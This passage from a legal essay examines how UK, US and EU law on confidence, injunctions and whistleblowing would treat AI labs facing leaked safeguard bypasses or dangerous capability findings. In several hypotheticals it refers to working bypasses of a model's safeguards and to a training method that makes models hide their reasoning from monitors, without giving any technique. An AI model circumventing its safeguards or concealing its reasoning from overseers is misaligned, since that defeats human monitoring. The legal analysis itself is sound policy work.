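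The duty can pass along a chain of recipients who know the information is confidential. Lord Goff reasoned that if Wright still owed a duty after publication, so would every bookseller who knew where the book came from, which he thought absurd for a book already on sale everywhere. Until a bypass is that widely available, anyone who reposts it knowing it is confidential can be liable, though each repost also brings it closer to the public domain.

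A court can grant an injunction against someone who has not been identified. In *ZAB v Persons Unknown* (2026), which 5RB describes, a company obtained one after someone posted some of its stolen data online. But an anonymous user abroad may ignore an injunction, so the lab will often do better to approach the platform.

#### A platform that hosts the file

A hosting company stores millions of files that none of its staff has read, so at first it has no guilty knowledge. UK regulations also protect hosts from damages over users' material if they do not know that it is unlawful and remove it quickly once they do. Under the rule reproduced in Open Rights Group's *Actual knowledge*, a court deciding whether a host knew considers, among other things, whether the host received a notice through its published contact details and whether the notice gave the sender's name, the location of the material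 and the reason it was unlawful. These rules do not prevent a court from ordering removal.

If a lab tells a platform only that a post is dangerous, the message may not count as notice of a breach of confidence. The lab must explain that the post contains its confidential information and how it knows. If a hobbyist worked out the bypass alone, the lab normally cannot truthfully say this and has to rely on the platform's own rules against harmful content.

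#### A stranger who finds the result independently

Someone who works out the training method in their own laboratory owes its first discoverer no duty of confidence, because they neither agreed to keep it secret nor received any information that could trouble their conscience. Trade secret statutes also permit independent discovery. Patent law is stricter, as Lord Neuberger pointed out, because infringement requires no knowledge of the patent. A person can infringe even if they "thought the invention up" for themselves.

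A stranger who learns the result by studying a released model is usually free too, if Jacob J was right about the coin-recognition device. A licence can change this. *Surreptitious takings of confidential information* argues that if a customer accepts a term against reverse engineering and then breaks it, equity will also impose a duty of confidence over the secrets the customer discovers. It makes a similar argument about information obtained through criminal hacking. The source of the material also matters. In *Volkswagen v Garcia*, the doubtful origin of the software counted against the academics who had studied it. A person who downloads an official release and tests it at home avoids these problems, unless its licence restricts testing.

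### Several labs close to the same result

Frontier labs build on much of the same published research, and two or three of them may reach the same training method within months of each other. Since none can stop the others from publishing, the method stays secret only as long as every lab that has found it chooses to keep it secret, even if the most cautious lab has signed strict contracts.

A lab that has copied the method will naturally claim to have discovered it independently. The accuser has to prove where it came from, and similar results are weak evidence. In the travel agents' case, the trial judge said that the two companies' having customers in common "proved nothing" by itself, because the recruits might have known those customers personally or found them in public sources. Dated records of experiments are more persuasive, though a court may have to decide whether they are genuine.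 In the mosquito-net case, Skovmand and Larsen gave a false account of how they had developed their product and supported it with forged documents. The trial judge needed a 16-day hearing to deal with the many disputed questions.

Even if the first lab proves a leak, it may get only short protection if others could soon have found the method honestly. MyLawyer's *Confidentiality law* explains that a court can measure the head start from a leaked secret by the time lawful reverse engineering would have taken. If a rival would have needed six weeks to work out the method from a released model, the first lab might get an injunction for about six weeks. That might protect a product launch, but it would do little to reduce the danger of a method that makes every later model harder to monitor.

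These rules also make it awkward for one lab to warn another. Suppose a lab finds that a promising training method makes a model hide its reasoning, and offers to brief its competitors in confidence. A competitor already close to the same method may decline, perhaps on its lawyers' advice, because it would later struggle to prove that it developed its own version independently. To address this, the labs could agree in advance that the briefing does not restrict work the competitor has already recorded.

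## Court orders to stop publication

A lab that learns of a planned or recent leak wants a court to stop it before other people copy the finding. Money cannot undo a leak, so the hearing for an interim injunction is usually the most important one. If the judge refuses the injunction and the finding spreads, there will be no secret left to protect at trial. If the judge grants it, the defendant may settle or never appear in court, and the temporary order then has the effect of a final one.

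English judges consider harm to people other than the claimant when they decide whether damages would be enough. In the High Court case *Barts Health NHS Trust v Persons Unknown* (2025), hackers had stolen payment records from a London hospital trust and put them on the dark web. Cavanagh J thought it self-evident that damages were inadequate, because the trust was mainly trying to protect its patients and the hackers would ignore an award. That reasoning helps a lab whose own loss from a leak is small. But the patients had a right to privacy in the stolen records, whereas the likely victims of a bypass have no rights in it, so a judge would have to extend the reasoning to protect them.

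### The tests for an interim order

The usual test for an order before trial comes from *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), a House of Lords patent case. The claimant must show a serious issue to be tried, which means little more than that the claim is not hopeless. The judge then considers whether damages at trial could make up for what either side might lose in the meantime and, if that does not settle the matter, where the balance of convenience lies. In return for an order, the claimant normally promises (in a "cross-undertaking") to pay the defendant's losses if the court later decides that it should not have made the order.

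In a dispute over publication, this test would nearly always favour stopping publication, because a newspaper can still print its story after the trial, but information cannot be made secret again once it is published. Parliament set a stricter test in section 12(3) of the Human Rights Act 1998. A court may not restrain publication before trial unless the claimant is "likely to establish that publication should not be allowed", as quoted in the Law Gazette's *Raising the bar for confidence injunctions*.

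*Cream Holdings v Banerjee* (2004) settled what "likely" means. Ms Banerjee, an accountant, left a large Liverpool entertainment business with documents that she said showed serious wrongdoing, and gave them to the *Liverpool Echo* without payment. The paper ran stories alleging corruption. A judge stopped it from printing more because the company had a real prospect of winning at trial, but the House of Lords lifted the order for the material the paper already had. Lord Nicholls said that courts should be "exceedingly slow" to restrain publication unless the claimant will probably win (quoted in 5RB's *Interim Injunctions*).

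Lord Nicholls allowed for exceptions. A lower likelihood of success at trial can be enough if disclosure would have particularly grave consequences, or if the court needs a short order to give it time to hear the argument, according to Casemine's *Cream Holdings Ltd & Ors v. Banerjee & Ors*. His example of grave consequences was revealing the whereabouts of a person under threat. He accepted that such a claimant might deserve protection even with a weak case on confidentiality.

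A lab could use that allowance where the law is unsettled, for instance on whether a bypass is too "useless" to protect or whether the lab must show harm to itself. The allowance lets a judge act on an arguable duty of confidence before deciding whether the duty exists, but it gives no power over someone who plainly owes no duty, however dangerous the information. Lord Nicholls also had an identifiable person in mind, whereas a lab would be speaking for unknown people who might suffer if somebody used the bypass. A cautious judge would want evidence of that risk from someone other than the lab.

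Judges disagree on whether section 12(3) protects blackmailers. In *HCRG Care Limited v Persons Unknown* (2025), a group calling itself Medusa had stolen data from a healthcare company and demanded a ransom. The High Court judge held that the group was not exercising any right to free speech and applied only the *American Cyanamid* test. In the Barts case, Cavanagh J assumed that the section applied and found that the trust met the higher standard. The choice of test makes little difference against criminals with no defence, but it would matter a great deal against an employee who posts a capability result because they think the public should know about it. The higher standard would clearly apply in that case.

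### *Volkswagen v Garcia*

The closest English precedent for restraining dangerous research concerns Megamos Crypto, an anti-theft immobiliser system that prevents a car's engine from starting unless the car recognises a chip in the key. Thales, a French company, devised the system's algorithm in the mid-1990s and licensed it to a Swiss chip maker, EM Microelectronic. EM sold the chips to Delphi, which supplied complete immobilisers to Volkswagen and many other car makers, according to Communications of the ACM.

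The academics Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Baris Ege found three weaknesses in the system. Two came from weak secret keys and poor key updating, and nobody went to court over those. The third was in the design of the algorithm, and the academics planned to publish the algorithm to explain that weakness.

The manufacturers had never published the algorithm. The court heard that having the chip taken apart would cost about €50,000. The academics instead paid €1,000 for Tango Programmer, a Bulgarian program that can make keys for cars with these immobilisers. They studied the software and worked out the algorithm hidden inside it.

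The researchers told EM about the flaw in November 2012 and arranged to publish their paper at the USENIX Security conference in Washington in August 2013. EM was slow to respond, and Volkswagen did not hear about the paper until 23 May 2013. By then Garcia had moved from the Netherlands to the University of Birmingham, so Volkswagen could sue him in England. It first obtained an emergency order without notifying the academics. Birss J then heard both sides and gave his decision on 25 June.

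#### The judge's reasons

The academics argued that the algorithm was no longer secret because anyone could buy the program. They also said that the public had a right to know about the weakness, and that a thief would still need the car, a key and two days of computing. ipkitten1's *Secrets on wheels* (2013) reports that cutting the paper would mean a new peer review and a missed conference.

Birss J applied the *Cream Holdings* test and decided that the claimants would probably win at trial. Both sides argued on the basis that Jacob J's decision about the coin-recognition device was right, and that a buyer may therefore take a product apart to learn its secrets. But the judge thought that the maker of Tango Programmer had probably obtained the algorithm improperly. According to motorlaw's *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013), he called the program's origins "murky" and held it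 against the academics that they had made so little effort to find out where the algorithm came from. They therefore had notice that it was somebody else's secret.

The judge also had to decide who could sue. The secret probably belonged to Thales, so he added it to the case, but he let Volkswagen remain a claimant because its cars depended on the secrecy. This was somewhat more generous than the rule that defeated the consultant to the Greek government. By analogy, a company that builds its product on a lab's model might be able to join the lab in a claim over a leaked bypass. But Volkswagen still needed Thales as a co-claimant, and nobody suggested that a car owner could have sued.

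On the public interest, Birss J accepted that the risk of theft could be overstated. But the paper would reveal a new way to steal cars, and he saw no reason why sophisticated criminal gangs would not use it. He weighed "the high value of academic free speech" against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". The academics said they had followed responsible disclosure, the practice of warning a manufacturer before publishing a flaw. The judge called this "a self-justification by defendants for the conduct they have already decided to undertake". He thought responsible academics would have waited once they knew of Volkswagen's concerns.

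#### Two years of silence

The order required the academics to remove parts of the paper, and the judge allowed all but one of the cuts the claimants wanted. He thought the authors could still impress their colleagues by showing that they had derived the algorithm. They withdrew the paper rather than publish it with the cuts. In *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2013) posted a notice of the injunction and a hash, a string of characters calculated from the text, so they could later prove what the finished paper contained. Verdult still spoke at the conference in August, but he could not describe the flaw.

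The order was meant to last until trial, but the dispute ended in negotiation. According to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* (2015), the paper appeared in August 2015 after the researchers agreed to remove one sentence describing part of the chip's calculations. The compromise suggests that most of the paper could have come out earlier without revealing what mattered most to Volkswagen, although the two-year delay may also have reduced the number of vulnerable cars on the road.

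#### Carolina and Paterson's critique

Robert Carolina, a lawyer, and Kenneth Paterson, a cryptographer, soon criticised the judgment in a paper that barnoldlaw (2013) quotes at length. They mainly objected that the judge took responsible disclosure to mean only telling the manufacturer in advance. Security researchers also set a publication date at the start and keep to it, because otherwise companies in a long supply chain have little reason to hurry. The customary period is six weeks for software and six months for hardware, and the academics in this case had allowed nine months. The judge accepted that they were not to blame for Volkswagen finding out late.

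Carolina and Paterson were puzzled by how readily the judge concluded that Tango Programmer's maker had misappropriated the algorithm, and that the academics should have known. They doubted the risk to cars was as serious as he thought. They also noted that he accepted there were reasonably accessible ways to obtain the algorithm and publish it without the claimants' permission.

The danger of publication had little bearing on liability. If the academics had paid €50,000 to have the chip examined, they would probably have owed nobody a duty of confidence, even though their paper would have been just as useful to thieves. The danger counted in the claimants' favour only after they had shown that the algorithm probably came from a breach of confidence.

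The judge's attitude to deadlines is harder to dismiss. A fixed publication date makes sense if the manufacturer can repair the product by then. An immobiliser is a chip in a car, and a fix may take years to reach most owners. A bypass for an AI model that people have downloaded raises the same difficulty, but if the model runs only on the lab's own servers, a deadline of a few weeks is usually reasonable.

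Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher, objected that thieves would carry on as before while honest people would not know what was wrong. The motorlaw post replied that the companies knew, which was what mattered for a repair. Carolina and Paterson also predicted that the ruling would discourage this kind of research in the UK. Park and Thomas (2026) later studied researchers' experience of legal risk in *Above the Parapets* and found that it does deter good-faith security work, but they looked at anti-hacking law, not orders like this one.

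### The Dutch ruling on the Mifare Classic

A Dutch court had refused to restrain similar research five years earlier. The Mifare Classic was a wireless chip used in public transport cards, including the Dutch national card and London's Oyster card. In March 2008 researchers at Radboud University Nijmegen, where Verdult and Ege later worked, showed that the chip's security was flawed. They told the Dutch government and the manufacturer, NXP, in confidence, and sent NXP the article in June. Publication was due in October, and NXP asked for an injunction in early July.

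On 18 July, the court in Arnhem refused to stop publication. It accepted that a company's interests must be weighed against free speech, but gave great weight to publishing scientific results and to telling society about a product's defects so that people can act on them. Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) reported that the judge also found the researchers had taken due care. NXP had argued that publication would cause considerable damage to itself and to users around the world. Finextra's *Attack of the clones* quotes the court's response that the damage came from making and selling a defective chip. According to press reports collected in uvasrg's *NXP Lawsuit* (2008), the judge would allow limits on speech only for an "urgent and obvious threat to society".

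Both courts applied Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. Both groups of researchers had given the chip maker months of warning, but the courts drew opposite conclusions from this. The harms also differed, since cloning a travel card costs a transport company some fares, while a stolen car is a serious loss to its owner. The Mifare researchers had also obtained their results by studying the chip, without relying on software of doubtful origin. An English judge might well have refused NXP an order too, if Jacob J's view of reverse engineering is correct.

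A bypass that gave real help to someone planning an attack could justify an order even under the Dutch approach, because the threat would be urgent. An order would be harder to justify for a capability result that was only embarrassing. The remark that the damage comes from the product and not from the article would count strongly against a lab that had released a dangerous model and wanted to stop others from describing it.

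### How far an order reaches

#### People who know about the order

An interim injunction binds the person it is made against, but anyone else who knows of it and deliberately defeats its purpose can also be in contempt of court. The House of Lords confirmed this in 1991 in a case about the *Sunday Times*, which had printed an extract from *Spycatcher* while interim orders stood against the *Observer* and the *Guardian*. Bristows' *Injunctions taking the hackers to court* (2025) explains that an injunction's main value after a cyberattack may therefore be its effect on platforms and hosting companies, since the hacker is unlikely to obey it.

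A final injunction ordinarily binds only the parties, so outsiders have more freedom once it is granted, and a claimant can lose some protection by winning the case. In March 2026, in the ransomware case *ZAB v Persons Unknown*, Heather Williams J set out what the company would have to do if it wanted a wider order binding any non-party served with it. In 2023, in a case about Traveller encampments, the UK Supreme Court accepted that courts can grant injunctions against "newcomers", people who cannot yet be identified, if there are strong safeguards.

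#### People nobody can identify

A claimant can sue "persons unknown" by describing what they did. The description has to be clear enough for people to know whether it covers them. The High Court's July 2026 order in *HXS -v- persons unknown and others* identified some of the defendants by the email addresses, phone numbers and Telegram accounts they had used to contact the claimant. In the Barts case, the court also ordered the hackers to identify themselves and return or destroy the data.

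The hacker in the ZAB case ignored the order, and their only reply to the court papers was that the company had responded too slowly. Judges do not refuse an order because it might be disobeyed, but they expect the claimant to use the right procedure. In May 2026 Northern Ireland's High Court dismissed a claim about posts on the gossip site Tattle Life, over which a couple had earlier won £300,000 by default. 39 Essex Chambers' *Tattle Life* (2026) reports that the judge thought the couple should not have sued persons unknown. A lab with good reason to suspect a particular employee should name that person in its claim.

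#### Publishers abroad

An English court can allow a claimant to serve a defendant in another country, and in the Barts case the judge let the trust serve the defendant by emailing the address in the ransom demand. Enforcing an order abroad is a separate problem. After the HCRG order, the company wrote to an Italian website and an American one that had shown or linked to screenshots of a small part of the stolen data. The Italian site took down its articles. The American site kept its article, which discussed the injunction, but the screenshots it linked to disappeared. The company did not ask the court for an order against either site.

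Volkswagen had more success with a foreign publisher because the publisher needed the authors. The order covered the academics, their universities and "anyone who assists them", according to *Message from the 22nd USENIX Security Symposium Program Chair* (King and Henderson, 2015). USENIX is American, but it had nothing to print once the authors had withdrawn the paper. An English court could not stop an American website in this way if an anonymous leaker had already sent the site a complete file. An American court is also unlikely to enforce an English order that it could not have made itself.

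#### Copies already online

An English judge may still grant an order after some copies have appeared, as in *XXX v Persons Unknown*. Cavanagh J did so in the Barts case although the data had been on the dark web for more than three weeks, because only a limited number of people had downloaded it and the hackers had published it themselves. The order can help remove copies from ordinary websites, as happened for HCRG. New Zealand's High Court went further in January 2026, after hackers stole patient data from the company Manage My Health. According to TheLawyerMag's *High Court grants permanent injunction over data stolen in Manage My Health* (2026), the court required everyone holding the data to delete it immediately.

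An order can also draw attention to what it is meant to hide. In the Barts case, the judge sat in private because publicity might help people exploit the stolen data, and he put the most sensitive details in a confidential schedule. A court can even grant a super-injunction, which forbids people to reveal that the injunction exists. The Ministry of Defence obtained one in 2023 after the leak of a spreadsheet listing Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. Chamberlain J lifted it in July 2025, partly because the scale of the decisions it concealed made further secrecy "not feasible", as New Law Journal (2025) quotes him. A lab could more easily justify secrecy about the wording of a bypass than about the existence of a leak, because the public may need to know that a model is less safe than the lab has said.

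### Private claimants in the United States

American courts presume that an order like Birss J's is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v United States* (1971), the government tried to stop two newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against a prior restraint. Justice Stewart said he could not be sure publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. In *United States v Progressive* (1979), a federal judge did stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government had requested that order under a statute.

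The presumption also applies when a private claimant seeks the order, because a court order is an act of the state. A few weeks before the Pentagon Papers ruling, the Supreme Court struck down an order that a Chicago estate agent had won against leaflets criticising his business.

The Supreme Court later protected people who publish material that somebody else obtained illegally. In *Bartnicki v Vopper* (2001), an unknown person had recorded a phone call between two union officials during a pay dispute at a Pennsylvania school district. A radio host, Vopper, played the recording, and the officials sued under wiretapping laws. The Court ruled for Vopper because he had taken no part in the recording and the subject was of public concern. It expressly left open whether the same protection would apply to publishing trade secrets. Two of the six justices in the majority stressed that one speaker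 had seemed to threaten violence, which made safety a reason to publish.

In *Ford v Lane* (1999), a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop Robert Lane from posting Ford's internal documents on his website about Ford cars, although she thought he had probably broken the state's trade secret statute. Ford employees had given him the documents, and he knew they had promised the company secrecy. Lane himself had made no promise to Ford, and in the judge's view neither the company's commercial interest nor the way he had got the documents could justify a prior restraint.

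California's Supreme Court took a different view in *DVD Copy Control Association v Bunner* (2003). The association licensed the encryption that stops people from copying DVDs. Somebody extracted the secret from a licensed DVD player program, allegedly in breach of its licence, and posted software that defeated the encryption. Andrew Bunner republished the software on his website. The court accepted that computer code is speech, but held that an order protecting a trade secret was not a prior restraint if the defendant had knowingly misused the secret. It reasoned that the order was aimed at that misuse rather than at any opinion, and that the information was purely technical and added nothing to public debate.

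The facts closely resemble those of Volkswagen's case, and in both, someone extracted the secret from a commercial program. But the association won only the argument about free speech. The judges sent the case back, and in 2004 a lower court set the injunction aside, holding that the software had already spread too widely for the information to be a trade secret.

A lab in California would rely on *Bunner* and try to distinguish *Ford*, which does not bind the state's courts. Its case would be strongest on the training method, which is purely technical information. A bypass may not be a trade secret at all, and the lab would also have to answer the argument that a working bypass is news because it proves that the lab's safeguards fail. The digital rights group EFF notes in its guidance on security flaws that sample code for attacking a system describes the flaw but also works as a tool. A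 bypass is similar, so a lab would do well to ask only for an order against publishing the exact wording, which would leave people free to say that the bypass exists.

Someone who has promised secrecy is in a weaker position to resist an order to stop publication, because courts are more willing to enforce a voluntary agreement. This makes a confidentiality agreement even more important in California than in London.

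### A bypass posted at noon

Suppose someone posts a page from a lab's internal test notes on a public forum at noon on a working day. The page carries the lab's name and contains a working method for bypassing the safeguards of its latest model. The lab has offices in London and San Francisco.

In London, lawyers could ask for an urgent hearing that afternoon, or telephone the duty judge in the evening. They could do this before issuing the claim if they promised to issue it at once, as the trust did in the Barts case. They would need a witness statement that the page came from the lab, an explanation of the danger, and a draft order with the bypass in a confidential schedule. They would also have to tell the judge about anything that might help the poster's case, such as similar techniques that were already public or a sign that the poster was trying to expose wrongdoing.

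Section 12(2) requires a claimant to take all practicable steps to notify an absent defendant, unless there are compelling reasons not to. A message to the poster's forum account would often be enough, but if the lab feared that a warning would lead the poster to spread the file further, it could ask the judge to proceed without notice. The judge could then use the *Cream Holdings* allowance to make a short-term order and set a date for full argument. By evening the lab might well have an injunction against the poster, whether or not it knew the poster's name, and could email it to the forum and to other sites hosting copies.

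Getting an order that quickly would be unusual. In the ZAB case, the court acted four days after the first data appeared, and the Barts trust needed more than three weeks to get its order. But those claimants first had to work out what the hackers had taken, whereas a lab should recognise its own test notes within minutes.

If it is noon in San Francisco, the lab has less chance. California's state courts normally expect a claimant to notify the other side by 10 a.m. on the previous court day, although a judge may shorten this in exceptional circumstances. A federal judge can make a temporary order without notice for up to 14 days, but the Supreme Court held in 1968 that courts should not restrain speech without at least trying to reach the speaker. The lab's prospects then depend on who posted the page:

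| Poster | London by evening | California by evening |
|---|---|---|
| An employee with a confidentiality agreement | Probably an order against further disclosure | Possibly a temporary order under the agreement |
| A forum user who knows that the page leaked | Probably a short order until a full hearing | Probably nothing |
| A hobbyist who found the same bypass alone | No order for breach of confidence | No order on trade secret grounds |

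In California, the lab's best option may be to send the forum a copyright notice instead of seeking a court order. A federal statute protects websites from most claims over what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims. The lab normally owns the copyright in its test notes, and most large platforms remove material quickly when they receive a notice. The notice covers only the lab's wording, so other users can still explain the technique, and the lab has no copyright claim over a hobbyist's own post.

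An evening order in London could still be useful if only a few dozen people had seen the page. If the lab runs the model on its own servers, its engineers might close the bypass overnight, so the order would only have to slow the copying for a few hours. If people can download the model, the lab will have to show at the later hearing for full argument that there is still a secret to protect.

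## The public interest defence and the protection of whistleblowers

When a lab finds that its model can help someone make a weapon, the danger is a good reason to keep secret the procedure that elicited the ability, but also to disclose that the ability exists, because a government cannot prepare for a risk it does not know about. Judges can apply the public interest defence, which Lord Goff counted among the limits on the duty of confidence, to only part of a finding. Whistleblowing statutes add protection against dismissal, but most protect only workers who report certain kinds of danger or wrongdoing to certain people.

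### From fraud to danger

The defence dates from *Gartside v Outram* (1856), in which a firm of wool brokers sued to stop a former clerk from revealing how it did business. The clerk replied that the firm had been cheating its customers. The judge, Sir William Page Wood, held that this would be a good defence if true, because "there is no confidence as to the disclosure of iniquity". On his reasoning, the clerk had never owed a duty to hide the fraud, so the court did not need to weigh confidentiality against the public interest. This version of the rule would rarely help an AI researcher, since a lab that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model has not defrauded anyone.

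In *Initial Services v Putterill* (1967), the Court of Appeal widened the rule. A laundry company's sales manager had resigned and given the *Daily Mail* documents that he said showed laundries were secretly fixing prices. Lord Denning thought the defence covered any misconduct that ought to be disclosed in the public interest, but the person who received the information had to have a proper interest in it, as the police would for a crime.

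In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), the Court of Appeal held that the public interest defence does not require proof of misconduct. Lion made the Intoximeter, which police used to test drivers' breath for alcohol. Two former employees took internal papers that cast doubt on its accuracy and gave them to the *Daily Express*. The court let the newspaper publish because drivers might be losing their licences or going to prison over faulty readings. Stephenson LJ said that the press "may have a right and even a duty to publish" some confidential information, whatever the informer's motive.

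Internal test results showing that a lab's safeguards fail resemble the Lion papers. In both cases the public relies on a product it cannot check, and the maker has evidence that the product is unreliable. But nobody could have used the Lion papers to hurt anyone, whereas a report on failed safeguards may contain a working bypass. The Lion case therefore supports publishing the failure rate much more strongly than publishing the bypass.

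### The psychiatrist's report

*W v Egdell* (1989) is the English case closest to a warning about a dangerous AI finding. W had shot five people dead and wounded two others, and was in a secure hospital with no release date. He applied to a tribunal as a step towards release, and his solicitors hired a psychiatrist, Dr Egdell, to write a supporting report. Egdell instead concluded that W was still dangerous and had a long-standing interest in explosives. The solicitors withdrew the application and refused to pass the report on. Egdell sent it to the hospital's medical director, and a copy later reached the Home Secretary, who had a say in any release.

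W sued for breach of confidence and lost. The Court of Appeal accepted that Egdell owed him a duty of confidence, but Bingham LJ held that a psychiatrist could tell the responsible authorities about a real risk to the public if they might otherwise make a decision without adequate information. Egdell still could not lawfully have sold the report to a newspaper.

An evaluator is in much the same position as Dr Egdell if a lab commissions an assessment, dislikes the result and shelves it while a government is deciding whether the model is safe to release. The evaluator could rely on *Egdell* to send the result to that government. A lab would answer that Dr Egdell was warning about one identified man, W, who had a history of killing, while the danger from a model depends on what unknown people might do with it. That difference affects how strong the evidence has to be, but it doesn't seem to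 exclude the defence, since the people at risk from W were also unknown. The decision permits the evaluator to disclose the result but does not require it to.

### Why the recipient matters

The Court of Appeal had already favoured disclosure to official bodies over publication in the press in *Francome v Mirror Group Newspapers* (1984). The *Daily Mirror* had bought illegal recordings of a champion jockey's phone calls and said the tapes revealed breaches of the rules of racing. The judges stopped publication until trial. Sir John Donaldson thought that if the tapes did reveal wrongdoing, the paper could serve the public interest by taking them to the police or the Jockey Club.

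Lion had similarly argued that any concerns about its machine belonged with the Home Office, but the Home Office had approved the machine and was publicly defending it, which weakened the argument. The press may therefore be a proper recipient if the official recipient has already sided with the maker. A researcher could make the same case for bypassing a government body that had endorsed a model, but would need more than a suspicion that officials favoured the company.

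A promise of secrecy does not exclude the public interest defence, though the Court of Appeal has suggested since *Egdell* that an express contract may weigh more heavily than a duty implied by the circumstances. Employees face a larger difficulty because a judge weighs the interests only after the disclosure. Someone who leaks a capability result in good faith may learn a year later that the defence fails because a letter to a regulator would have been enough.

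### The Employment Rights Act

In 1998, Parliament added a more predictable set of rules to the Employment Rights Act 1996, after inquiries into disasters such as the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* had found that staff knew about the dangers beforehand. A worker's report is a "protected disclosure" under the Act only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several listed problems, including crimes, breaches of legal duties and danger to anyone's health or safety. A researcher who reports a danger to health or safety therefore does not need to identify a broken law.

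The danger must already exist or be "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted "likely" in the section's provision on legal duties to mean more probable than not. A researcher who sees a one in fifty chance that a model will help somebody kill thousands might fail that test. They could argue that exposing people to such a chance endangers them now, whether or not an attack happens. That seems the more natural reading of "endangered", but no appeal court has applied it to an AI model.

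The conditions become stricter as the information travels further:

- To tell the employer, the worker needs only the reasonable beliefs already described.
- To tell a "prescribed person", a regulator or other body on an official list, the worker must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within that body's remit.
- To tell anyone else, including a journalist, the worker must in addition not be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. Normally the worker must also have raised the matter already, or reasonably fear retaliation or a cover-up.
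- If the failure is exceptionally serious, the worker may skip that last step, but the disclosure must still be reasonable, and the identity of the recipient counts.

The list of prescribed persons includes the Health and Safety Executive, whose remit extends to dangers that a business creates for the public. It is doubtful whether that remit covers a model that could help an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute has no regulatory powers, and unless ministers add it to the list, a researcher who writes to it has to meet the stricter conditions for other recipients.

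Dismissing a worker for making a protected disclosure is automatically unfair, regardless of length of service, and compensation is uncapped. Section 43J voids any term in an agreement between a worker and their employer to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. A lab's confidentiality clause therefore cannot stop an employee from reporting a dangerous capability result to the right regulator, but it still applies when the employee talks to friends at other labs.

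The Act protects staff of outside evaluators less well. An evaluator's employee can report a lab's failings to the lab on the same easy terms as to their own employer, and the evaluator may not punish them for it. But section 43J does not normally apply to a separate secrecy agreement between the employee and the lab, and the Act does not stop the lab from ending the evaluator's access. The employee would have to rely on *Egdell*. The Act also gives no protection if the disclosure is itself a crime, which matters to government staff bound by official secrecy laws.

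### American and European exceptions

In 2016, the US Congress added a narrow immunity to the trade secret statutes. Under section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". A person may also include the secret in a court document filed under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors, or lose the right to claim extra damages and legal fees from anyone they did not tell.

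The immunity would rarely cover a finding that shows only what an AI system can do, because it depends on a suspected violation of law. It does not stop an employer from dismissing the person who reports, and its wording does not cover contract claims. It is also hard to use early in a lawsuit. In *Unum v Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had removed documents and given them to his lawyer. The federal judge refused to dismiss the claim at that stage because nothing yet showed what the employee had taken or whether he meant to use it only to report wrongdoing.

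The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects employees, self-employed contractors, volunteers, unpaid trainees and the staff of suppliers, so it would cover most evaluators. They must have reasonable grounds to believe that they are reporting a breach of EU law in one of the fields the directive covers. The EU's AI Act applies the directive to breaches of its own rules. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking it. A person may go straight to the authorities. The directive protects public disclosure if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. Even then, the person must reasonably believe that each piece of information is necessary to reveal the breach.

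The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive has a matching exception. A court must reject a trade secret claim against someone who disclosed the secret to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, if they acted to protect the general public interest. "Misconduct" covers more than illegal acts, but a lab that has merely discovered an alarming result may not have committed misconduct.

### SB 53 and its threshold

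Kokotajlo and the other signatories of the 2024 open letter complained about this gap, arguing that ordinary whistleblower protections concentrate on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. According to Computer Weekly, the letter asked companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. The signatories would use that channel first once it existed, but wanted to remain free to tell the public until then. The English cases put recipients in a similar order, but the English rules make disclosure to the press harder to justify, even where the official route is imperfect.

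California responded first with SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026 and also makes labs publish safety information. Its whistleblower rules protect employees who report that a developer has broken the statute, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) gives the definition as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

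A test showing that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon fits this definition well. A training method that hides a model's reasoning is a harder case, since the researcher would have to connect it to a loss of control on that scale. The statute also excludes risks from information publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, so a lab might argue that the model had only repeated textbook material.

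The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role with power to investigate. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors lost their protection when legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections. An engineer who came across the same test result by chance would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations.

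Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls the law's threshold unprecedented and expects companies to exploit every qualification in court. She points out that the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation without requiring a minimum loss. She also argues that a whistleblower would need more than a good-faith belief. The standard is reasonable cause to believe, so the employee needs evidence but does not have to prove that the catastrophe would happen. Her criticism of the remedies is harder to answer, because the statute provides for court orders and legal fees but does not spell out back pay or damages. She also finds it unclear whether Congress counts as a federal authority.

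Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on any investigation. A good internal channel suits hazardous findings because the information never leaves the company, but its value depends on who runs it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that reports under OpenAI's whistleblowing policy, published in October 2024, go through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The article also describes executives' fear that staff will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing.

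### The federal bill

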